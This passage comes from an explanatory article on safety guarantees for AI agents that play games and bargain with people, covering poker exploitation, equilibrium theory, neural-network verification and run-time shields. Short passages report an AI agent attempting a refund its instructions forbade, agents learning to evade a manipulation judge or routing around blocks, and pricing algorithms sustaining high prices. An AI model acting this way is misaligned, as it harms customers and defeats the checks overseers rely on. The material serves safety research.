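|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Uniform | Pass | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | Always paper | Rock | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 1 |

The account excludes points won by luck. In round 1 the program may draw paper and beat rock, but uniform play averages 0 against rock, so the account does not change. If the program also risked points it had won by luck, it would lose its guarantee. Suppose it plays uniformly in the first of two rounds and, if it wins, risks the point by playing paper in the second. An opponent who knows this will play scissors. The program then finishes with an average of 0 if it won or tied the first round and −1 if it lost, which gives an overall average of −1/3.

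In poker the program sees only part of the opponent's strategy, so it counts the smallest gift consistent with the actions and cards it has seen.

### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

These algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy. For full-size poker, programs typically solve a simplified game that treats similar hands and bet sizes as the same, then translate the solution back to the full game. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, which a perfect opponent could beat by some margin.

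Jeary and Turrini lower the floor on the player's average payoff. Their algorithms are "prime-safe", meaning that the player never does worse on average than its starting strategy would against its worst opponent. If a player starts with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, this floor is −0.1 a round. Accepting that possible loss makes exploitation possible in rock-paper-scissors, because even ordinary moves by the opponent now count as gifts. When the opponent plays rock, the player gains an average of 0.1 above the floor. Scissors gives it 0.2, and paper, the opponent's best response, gives it nothing. After nine rocks, the player can risk a round of always playing paper.

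Jeary and Turrini tested their algorithms on simplified poker and suggest the same approach for games with more than two players, where it is unclear which strategy is best. But the player has to know its own worst case, which is hard to compute in a very large game.

### Agents that check their own exploits

In July 2026, Li and Huang published a method that replaces the account with a fixed budget. The user sets the most the agent may risk, for example 0.15 chips a hand. The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. When a frequency clearly departs from equilibrium, the agent updates its model of the opponent with the smallest departure that fits the data. It then solves a version of the game in which the opponent partly follows this model and partly plays freely. Giving the model more weight usually raises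 both the expected profit and the risk.

Before playing the resulting strategy, the agent searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply. This reply determines the certificate, which is the most the strategy can lose per hand on average, relative to the game's value. If the certificate exceeds the budget, the agent discards the strategy and tries another that gives the model less weight. An error in the model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it cannot make the expected loss exceed the budget, even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

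The certificate is calculated, with a small numerical error, so it has no confidence level. The method's 95% confidence applies to detecting habits. Against an opponent who never changes strategy, and under some simplifying assumptions, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever reporting a departure that isn't there. The loss in an actual match also depends on the cards, so the certificate does not cap it.

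The main test consisted of 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, against 24 scripted opponents. Gains in the table are averages over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Largest possible average loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Certified strategy, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
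| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The third method used the same model of the opponent and won slightly more, but it risked over 13 times the budget.

Li and Huang also had adaptive opponents attack the agent for 12,000 hands in each of three games: Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player. The expected loss stayed within the certificate, up to numerical error, in all 36,000 hands. In Leduc, one opponent pretended to have a weakness and then punished the agent for responding to it. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

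Evidence about opponents' habits often accumulated slowly. In the larger version of Leduc, the agent gained only 0.008 chips a hand over 800 hands. Small departures spread over many decisions, which are common in human play, were especially hard to confirm. Of 12 Leduc opponents with such habits, the agent exploited one in 800-hand matches and seven in 5,000-hand matches. All the opponents were programs, so the gains may differ against people, but a person who plays the same agent for months gives it much more evidence.

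An agent can also investigate some of a person's habits without weakening its own guarantee. In poker, a fold ends the hand before anyone shows their cards. A program that learns only from hands that reach a showdown, where the cards are revealed, never learns which hands its opponent folds, and more data only makes it more confident in a wrong estimate. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) has the program steer some hands towards a showdown, using only plans that respect its floor. The program then works out how often the opponent folds each kind of hand from how often that kind stays in. In a test over a million hands against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, this raised the gain the program could certify by about 43% compared with learning from public actions alone. To investigate other habits this way, the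 program has to accept a lower floor.

### What the same mathematics gives the person

These methods protect only the agent that exploits its opponent's habits. Limiting that agent's risk doesn't reliably limit the opponent's losses. Against one opponent in Leduc poker who called too often, Li and Huang found a strategy that gained 46% as much as the full best response while being only 6% as exploitable.

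But the person can use the same checks. Guo proves that a player who chooses only among strategies that meet a floor will keep that floor, even against opponents who adapt. This follows because each of those strategies meets the floor by definition. The floor holds however the player chooses among them, even if someone persuades the player to pick a particular one.

In the game with Top and Bottom, suppose the person is content to secure 0.1 a round instead of 0.2. The two sums show that playing Top between 37% and 45% of the time is enough. The opponent may talk the person into any percentage in this range, with flattery or false statistics, and the person will still average at least 0.1. A software assistant could enforce the range and draw each move at random for the person.

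An assistant that plays on the person's behalf could also come with a certificate like the one Li and Huang's agent computes. Its strategy is written down, so in a small enough game an independent checker could calculate exactly how much it can lose. For people who play for themselves, the checker would first have to estimate their strategy from past choices, so the result would be a statistical estimate that would no longer hold if they changed their habits.

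These protections guarantee the value of the game, which may be negative. If a casino game costs the player 5 cents a round under perfect play, a maximin strategy guarantees an average loss of no more than 5 cents a round, and the player can do better only by not playing.

### Bargaining

In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself is also the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. This payoff is called the game's value, and even a perfect opponent cannot exploit a strategy that guarantees it. The guarantee is much weaker in bargaining. Either side can refuse to deal, so the most a player can guarantee itself is the payoff it gets if there is no deal.

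In the earlier example, the seller would accept $20 and the buyer would pay up to $70. A buyer who accepts any price up to $70 has an exploitability of zero, because the worst result is to gain nothing, and no strategy can guarantee the buyer more than that. Yet a seller who asks for $69 takes $49 of the $50 total gain. Neither a price ceiling of $70 nor the cap on what a planner can earn from a learner without swap regret prevents this.

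A better alternative would protect the buyer more than a better strategy would. If another seller makes a firm offer of $40, the buyer can fall back on it to secure a gain of at least $30, regardless of how well the buyer or the first seller negotiates.

In other games where interests partly overlap, an opponent can exploit the safest strategy. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who always swerves is guaranteed at least −1, the maximin value. But an opponent who knows this will drive straight and get 1 every time.

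In one equilibrium, both drivers swerve 90% of the time and average −0.1. This average is better for the cautious driver, but it is not guaranteed, because it depends on how often the other driver swerves. Against someone who always drives straight on, the same strategy averages −1.9.

Ganzfried's compromise, called safe equilibrium, assumes that the other player is hostile with some chosen probability and otherwise rational. In Chicken, a driver who puts this probability below 10% should swerve 90% of the time, and one who puts it above 10% should always swerve. The driver must therefore estimate how likely the opponent is to be hostile, which the maximin guarantee did not require.

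Both sides may also be able to agree on changes that leave nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* studies whether people who let representatives play for them can jointly give new instructions that guarantee everyone at least what they would have got under the original ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for such improvements through promises whose violation the other side can detect. These guarantees depend on assumptions about play, such as that players avoid strategies that are always worse than another. They are also relative to what would have happened otherwise, so if that is a sale at $69, an improvement could still leave the buyer with little more than $1.

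An agent that acts for a group faces the same limit. Feige, Feldman and Tennenholtz show that an agent playing for several people can guarantee each of them at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff the other players could hold them to, without assuming that the remaining player is rational. But a seller can refuse a group of buyers too, so in bargaining this value is still the payoff from no deal. A group may get a better price because the seller has more to lose by refusing, but that argument depends on the seller's goals.

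### Whether agents that reason reach a fair equilibrium

If a worst-case guarantee secures so little, the weaker party might hope that repeated play between intelligent agents reaches a reasonable outcome. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium without special training.

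The proof requires agents to update their beliefs about the other players' strategies by Bayes' rule as they observe play, and to respond to those beliefs in ways that become nearly optimal over time. Instead of maximising exactly, an agent can draw one theory of its opponent at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each theory, and respond to that one. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does.

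The theorem makes several further assumptions:

- The same game repeats forever, and every player sees all past actions.
- Each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means that they do not rule out what the others will actually do.
- The game is not of the kind in which learning and responding well conflict. This excludes rock-paper-scissors.

The players may start without knowing their own payoffs, as long as they can learn them from noisy results. The conclusion applies only to the moves the players actually make, not to how they would respond to other moves.

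Kang tested agents built on a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games. Consistent with the theory, agents that only predicted the next move generally failed to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards, while agents that inferred a whole strategy and planned ahead succeeded. Kang gave the second group an explicit procedure for doing this, so their success does not show that models reason this way unprompted. The experiments also do not show what happens between unequal players, because each agent faced a copy of itself.

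The assumptions are especially doubtful in a contest between a person and a stronger agent. Every player has to meet the conditions, but people often keep making choices that lose them money, as the poachers and the colour-guessers did. The grain of truth condition may fail because a capable agent can use a strategy that the person has never considered. The theorem also assumes that the game never ends, but most dealings do, and the trustee that repaid generously and then kept everything in the last round profited from that.

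Even when play converges to an equilibrium, that equilibrium need not be fair. Suppose the buyer and seller meet every day. If the seller always asks for $69 and the buyer accepts nothing higher, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The same is true at $45 or $21. The theorem does not determine which of these prices the agents will reach. In repeated Chicken, which meets Kang's condition on games, one driver can swerve in every round of an equilibrium while the other drives straight.

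An equilibrium among sellers can also hurt people who are not players in the game, such as customers. Kang cites evidence that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and such a market may be stable.

A player in equilibrium always gets at least the payoff it could guarantee on its own, because otherwise it would switch to the strategy that guarantees it. In bargaining, that minimum is again the payoff from no deal, which the weaker side could get without any theorem about the other side's reasoning.

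## From a verified model to a deployed agent and a real person

A proof about an encounter applies to a mathematical model of it. In the lamp example, the model was easy to trust because the seller could only name prices or leave, the buyer followed a short rule, and "paid ≤ 10" expressed exactly what the buyer wanted. But a deployed agent may talk, choose its actions through a network with billions of parameters, and change from one month to the next. The person dealing with it may act differently after learning that it is an AI, and may want something that no formula captures.

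### Proofs about trained networks

A designer can list the states of a small program, but a trained agent usually chooses its actions through a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). To verify such a network, the designer specifies a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that reads distance sensors and moves forward, left or right. The designer specifies every reading that an obstacle straight ahead could produce, allowing for sensor noise, and the verifier tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any of them.

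The most successful tools do this by calculating bounds. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and adds up two units, max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x). The sum is always 1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that each is at most 1, so it can only show that the sum is at most 2 and cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1.6. If the verifier splits the input range at 0.5, then in each half one unit is at most 0.5 and the other at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5, which completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds but also split the hard cases, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

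An annual competition shows what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check | Time limit per problem |
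|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings stay in the right class | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice is safe over ranges of five inputs | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label stays the same under tiny changes to the image | 100 seconds |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when one or more pixels change | 20 minutes on average |

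The largest network had about as many parameters as a very small language model, but the tools only had to check small changes to particular images. Language models are transformers, and the vision transformers in the table had two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a conversation. One of them must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each question and took the smallest box containing the numbers for those rewordings. The tools then had to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. The proof does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

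All these properties concern single decisions, and an agent can stay within a limit at every step and still do harm over time. For example, a pricing agent that never raises its price by more than 1% at once can double it in 70 steps. Marzari and colleagues consider single-step verification mature but report that the number of states quickly explodes when checking whole sequences of decisions. They list networks with memory, transformers, and settings with several agents or an adversary as open problems. A bargaining agent may involve all of these.

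For networks with memory, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a violation. The method took milliseconds in the paper's tests, while exact methods scaled badly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) predicts that the field will move in this direction, accepting somewhat weaker guarantees to handle larger models.

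### Proofs about language models

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways because it chooses its words partly at random. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a reply meets a requirement. It builds a tree of possible replies, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished reply. A separate program checks each finished reply. Suppose the replies that pass add up to 55% of the probability and those that fail add up to 15%. The remaining 30% belongs to unfinished replies, which could still pass or fail, so the probability of passing is between 55% and 85%.

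Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke bad output. Each prompt took about two minutes to check. For the largest model, they checked 300 prompts to see whether the replies contained insecure code. Their tool proved that the chance of a secure reply was below 90% for 155 prompts and at least 90% for 25, and left 120 undecided.

This is a proof about a large language model, but it covers only one prompt at a time and replies of at most 32 tokens. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Messages in a negotiation are often longer than 32 tokens, and each one depends on what the person has just written.

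Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, identifies a more basic obstacle to verification. The designers of an ordinary trading program specify its strategy in advance, but a language-model agent given a goal works out what to do while it runs, with tools and in surroundings that nobody fully modelled, so there is no complete strategy to verify beforehand. Foster adds that the agent's permissions and interfaces still limit it, and a designer may be able to verify those limits without verifying the agent.

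### Restricting actions at run time

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition in which the shield specifies which actions are allowed in each state. The shield lets an allowed action through and replaces a forbidden one. The agent's policy remains unverified, but the agent cannot carry out a forbidden action.

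In a simple example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), language models haggle in a simulated market, and a software shield intercepts any purchase above the buyer's budget and makes the buyer's model respond again. The shield prevents a buyer with a budget of $25.83 from paying the list price of $34.99, whatever the seller writes. But it does nothing to get a better price for a buyer with a budget of $38.37, who can afford the list price.

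More complex rules can depend on what has already happened. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for customer service agents. Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that issues refunds, an automated solver checks whether this would break a formal rule, given the record of earlier steps. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one that had paid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions forbade it, but the same kind of agent under Agent-C refused.

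| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The rules therefore did not make the agents less useful in these tests. But the rules cover only the agents' tool use, so an agent that obeys all of them could still mislead a customer in the chat.

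*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a run-time check can enforce without ever blocking an agent that would have complied. In the terms of temporal logic, such a check can enforce a rule that something never happens, but not a rule that something eventually happens. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on payments exactly by keeping a running total. It cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it.

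Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. To enforce "never email personal information to strangers", the software needs a judge that recognises personal information, and any such judge makes mistakes. Ray proves that no combination of judges can beat the best trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked messages that the available information allows. Tests on recorded messages may also be misleading, because a blocked agent may try something else.

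A shield that allows some risk needs a model of each action's outcomes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods assume designers know the relevant probabilities, but designers seldom know them. Its method estimates a range for each probability from data and guarantees safety, with high confidence, for the worst values in the range.

Checking each action separately may not be enough either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that standard shields of this type do not guarantee the intended level of safety. They can allow two actions that each look acceptable but together make the bad outcome certain.

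### When the agent changes

A company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, but the bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues compute hold only for the exact parameters they checked, so any further training requires a new proof. In the poker tests described earlier, GPT-5.3 played so much better than GPT-4 that a proof relying on GPT-4's mistakes would not have held for GPT-5.3.

A guarantee that covers every possible action still holds after such a change. The buyer's price limit holds against a new seller, and a verified shield keeps working when its owner retrains the agent it constrains. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) points out that designers can use any learning algorithm with a shield that sits outside the learning process.

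The opponent can also change. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in a small grid world where an adversary chases the agent. The software computes the shield against the adversary's worst possible behaviour, so the guarantee also holds against a smarter adversary with the same moves. A new move, such as jumping over a wall, would invalidate the proof.

Shields that learn from data are more vulnerable. A shopping assistant's environment includes the seller's agent, so a shield built from last month's sales reflects how that agent behaved then, which may have changed. A seller could also behave well while the shield collects data and exploit the buyer afterwards. The adaptive shield mentioned earlier updates its model as new data arrive, but the agent has to try uncertain actions to produce those data, which makes it less safe in the meantime.

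### People who know they face an AI

People who believe they are playing against an AI may choose differently, even if the game is otherwise the same. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* tested this with 72 students, who played the three-player version of "guess two thirds of the average" for a £3 prize. The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium choice, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize.

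In fact, both models guessed 50. Any guess below 50 would have beaten them, so the students' mistaken belief did them no harm here. It could hurt them in a game where the best choice depends more on what the opponent does.

The evidence for a change in behaviour is moderate. Every student played against people first and may have learned from those games. Without the one session that began with this version of the game, the difference in averages falls from 6 points to 4.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

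In bargaining, labelling a player as human or AI can by itself affect what people get. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made all the decisions. The analysis covered 2,234 participants.

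| Result in groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms within deals, not from exclusion, and it persisted when all three players agreed. The gap was about the same size whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. People who send a software agent to bargain for them may therefore get worse offers than if they bargained themselves. A good agent might make up the difference, but the experiment could not test this because no software took part.

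These results affect any proof that relies on an assumption about how people choose. The designer can refit the rationality parameter to data from people who know they face an AI, though their expectations will probably change as they gain experience with such agents. The designer should also check the case in which people do not know they face an AI, as in the persuasion experiments.

### What conversation adds to the game

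The model of the lamp sale has only a few actions per round. A seller's language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step can write about 10^160 different 32-token messages, roughly the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. But the main difficulty is that a message can change the person's beliefs and goals, which most of the models described so far hold fixed.

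A designer can account for changes in belief by assuming that the agent can persuade the person of anything. In the earlier game with the deal, at λ = 1, a person who is certain of fair treatment accepts 73% of the time instead of 12%. If the agent could create that certainty in every round, the highest chance of at least one exploitation in ten rounds would rise from 72% to more than 99.99%. This bound holds whatever the agent says about its fairness, but it is too high to give the person useful protection.

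A platform could instead restrict the conversation to structured offers, such as a price and a delivery date. This would bring the real encounter closer to the verified model, but buyers could no longer ask questions and get useful explanations. Limiting the length and speed of messages is less drastic and reduced the AI models' advantage over human persuaders, but it proves nothing about any particular conversation.

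Another option is a spending limit that the buyer sets before the conversation and can raise only the next day, so that even a persuasive seller cannot get around it during the conversation. The seller may still persuade the buyer to raise the limit the next day. The designer then has to decide whether the guarantee should serve what the buyer wanted before the conversation or what the buyer wants afterward. The designer can't settle this with mathematics, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

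### Requirements that resist formal statement

Even with a perfect model of the agent and the person, the designer has to state what the agent must not do. One obvious requirement is that the agent must not manipulate the person, but each way of making this precise has problems.

| Possible requirement | Objection |
|---|---|
| The agent makes no false statements | It can still steer a choice with true statements by drawing attention to some features |
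| The conversation does not change the person's choice | This also rules out good advice |
| The person would choose the same with full information and time to think | Nobody observes that choice, so checking it needs a model of the person |
| A trained judge finds no manipulation | The judge makes mistakes, and an agent may learn to write messages that it misses |

The requirement about full information is probably the closest to what people mean by manipulation. It differs in type from the requirements in earlier sections because it compares what happened with what would have happened in another run, whereas a formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a single run.

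Fairness is easier to express in numbers, but reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a seller would accept $20, one buyer would pay up to $70 and another up to $40. An equal split of the gains means a price of $45 for the first buyer and $30 for the second. Anyone who thinks fairness means the same price for everyone would call this discrimination. But at a common price of $35, the first buyer gets 70% of the gain from the deal and the second only 25%. An equal split also requires knowing each buyer's true limit, which buyers have good reason to understate.

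Researchers often use a program to determine what counts as a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their bounds are relative to the program that checks the replies. Their tool treats a reply as toxic if a trained classifier gives it, or any opening part of it, a score of at least 0.5, so the exact proof covers the classifier's score rather than harmfulness itself.

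In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose treating fairness and safety as behaviour that depends on context, and studying them through observation and experiment. This approach suits requirements that people can recognise more easily than define. But observation covers only the cases researchers look at, and in Anthropic's office market, the people with the weaker agent gave little sign of noticing their loss.

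Designers can also replace a broad requirement with narrow ones that they can state exactly, such as a price limit or a ban on changing the terms after an agreement. Translating even a narrow requirement into a formula can introduce errors. One policy that Kamath and colleagues enforce requires refunds to go to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The formula they print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The shop's other software may check this, but a solver that confirms full compliance with the formula would not reveal that the formula differs from the policy.

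### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers aim for proofs of safety for advanced AI in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Unlike a set of tests, such a proof would cover every situation in the model.

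Critics object that the guarantees depend mostly on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best give guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. On this view, the processes behind the most serious threats are too complex to model well enough.

This objection is even stronger for encounters with people. Nobody has measured how people react to arbitrary sentences as well as engineers can measure the strength of steel. An opponent that profits from errors in the model may also find those errors, whereas steel does not adapt to exploit mistakes in engineers' calculations.

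Advocates can reply that Dalrymple and colleagues claim safety only relative to the world model, and that the model can include uncertainty. A designer who does not know how often people accept a deal can give the model a range of rates, or have it allow for any choice they might make. Engineers already rely on approximate models with safety margins when they certify bridges and aircraft. But a guarantee can be of little value if the range is wide enough, as when the model allows that the agent in the repeated deal could persuade people of anything.

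Ray describes recent systems that check an agent's actions at run time as examples of the guaranteed-safe approach. To enforce a spending limit, such a system needs a reliable record of payments and control over new ones, but no model of the buyer's mind or the seller's intentions. Most of the critics' objection therefore doesn't apply to such systems, but they also guarantee much less than Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for.

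Advocates also expect AI to make proofs take much less work, and there is some evidence for this. In the 2026 competition for verifying neural networks, second place went to Vibecheck, a tool that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, whose methods had taken years of research. The competition's main track grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. Kamath and colleagues found that leading language models can translate rules from plain language into the researchers' formal notation.

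Making proofs easier to obtain does not by itself produce an accurate model of a person. Even when people only had to choose between two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did somewhat better against a model of people than against real people. Researchers do not yet know how large this gap would be in open conversation.
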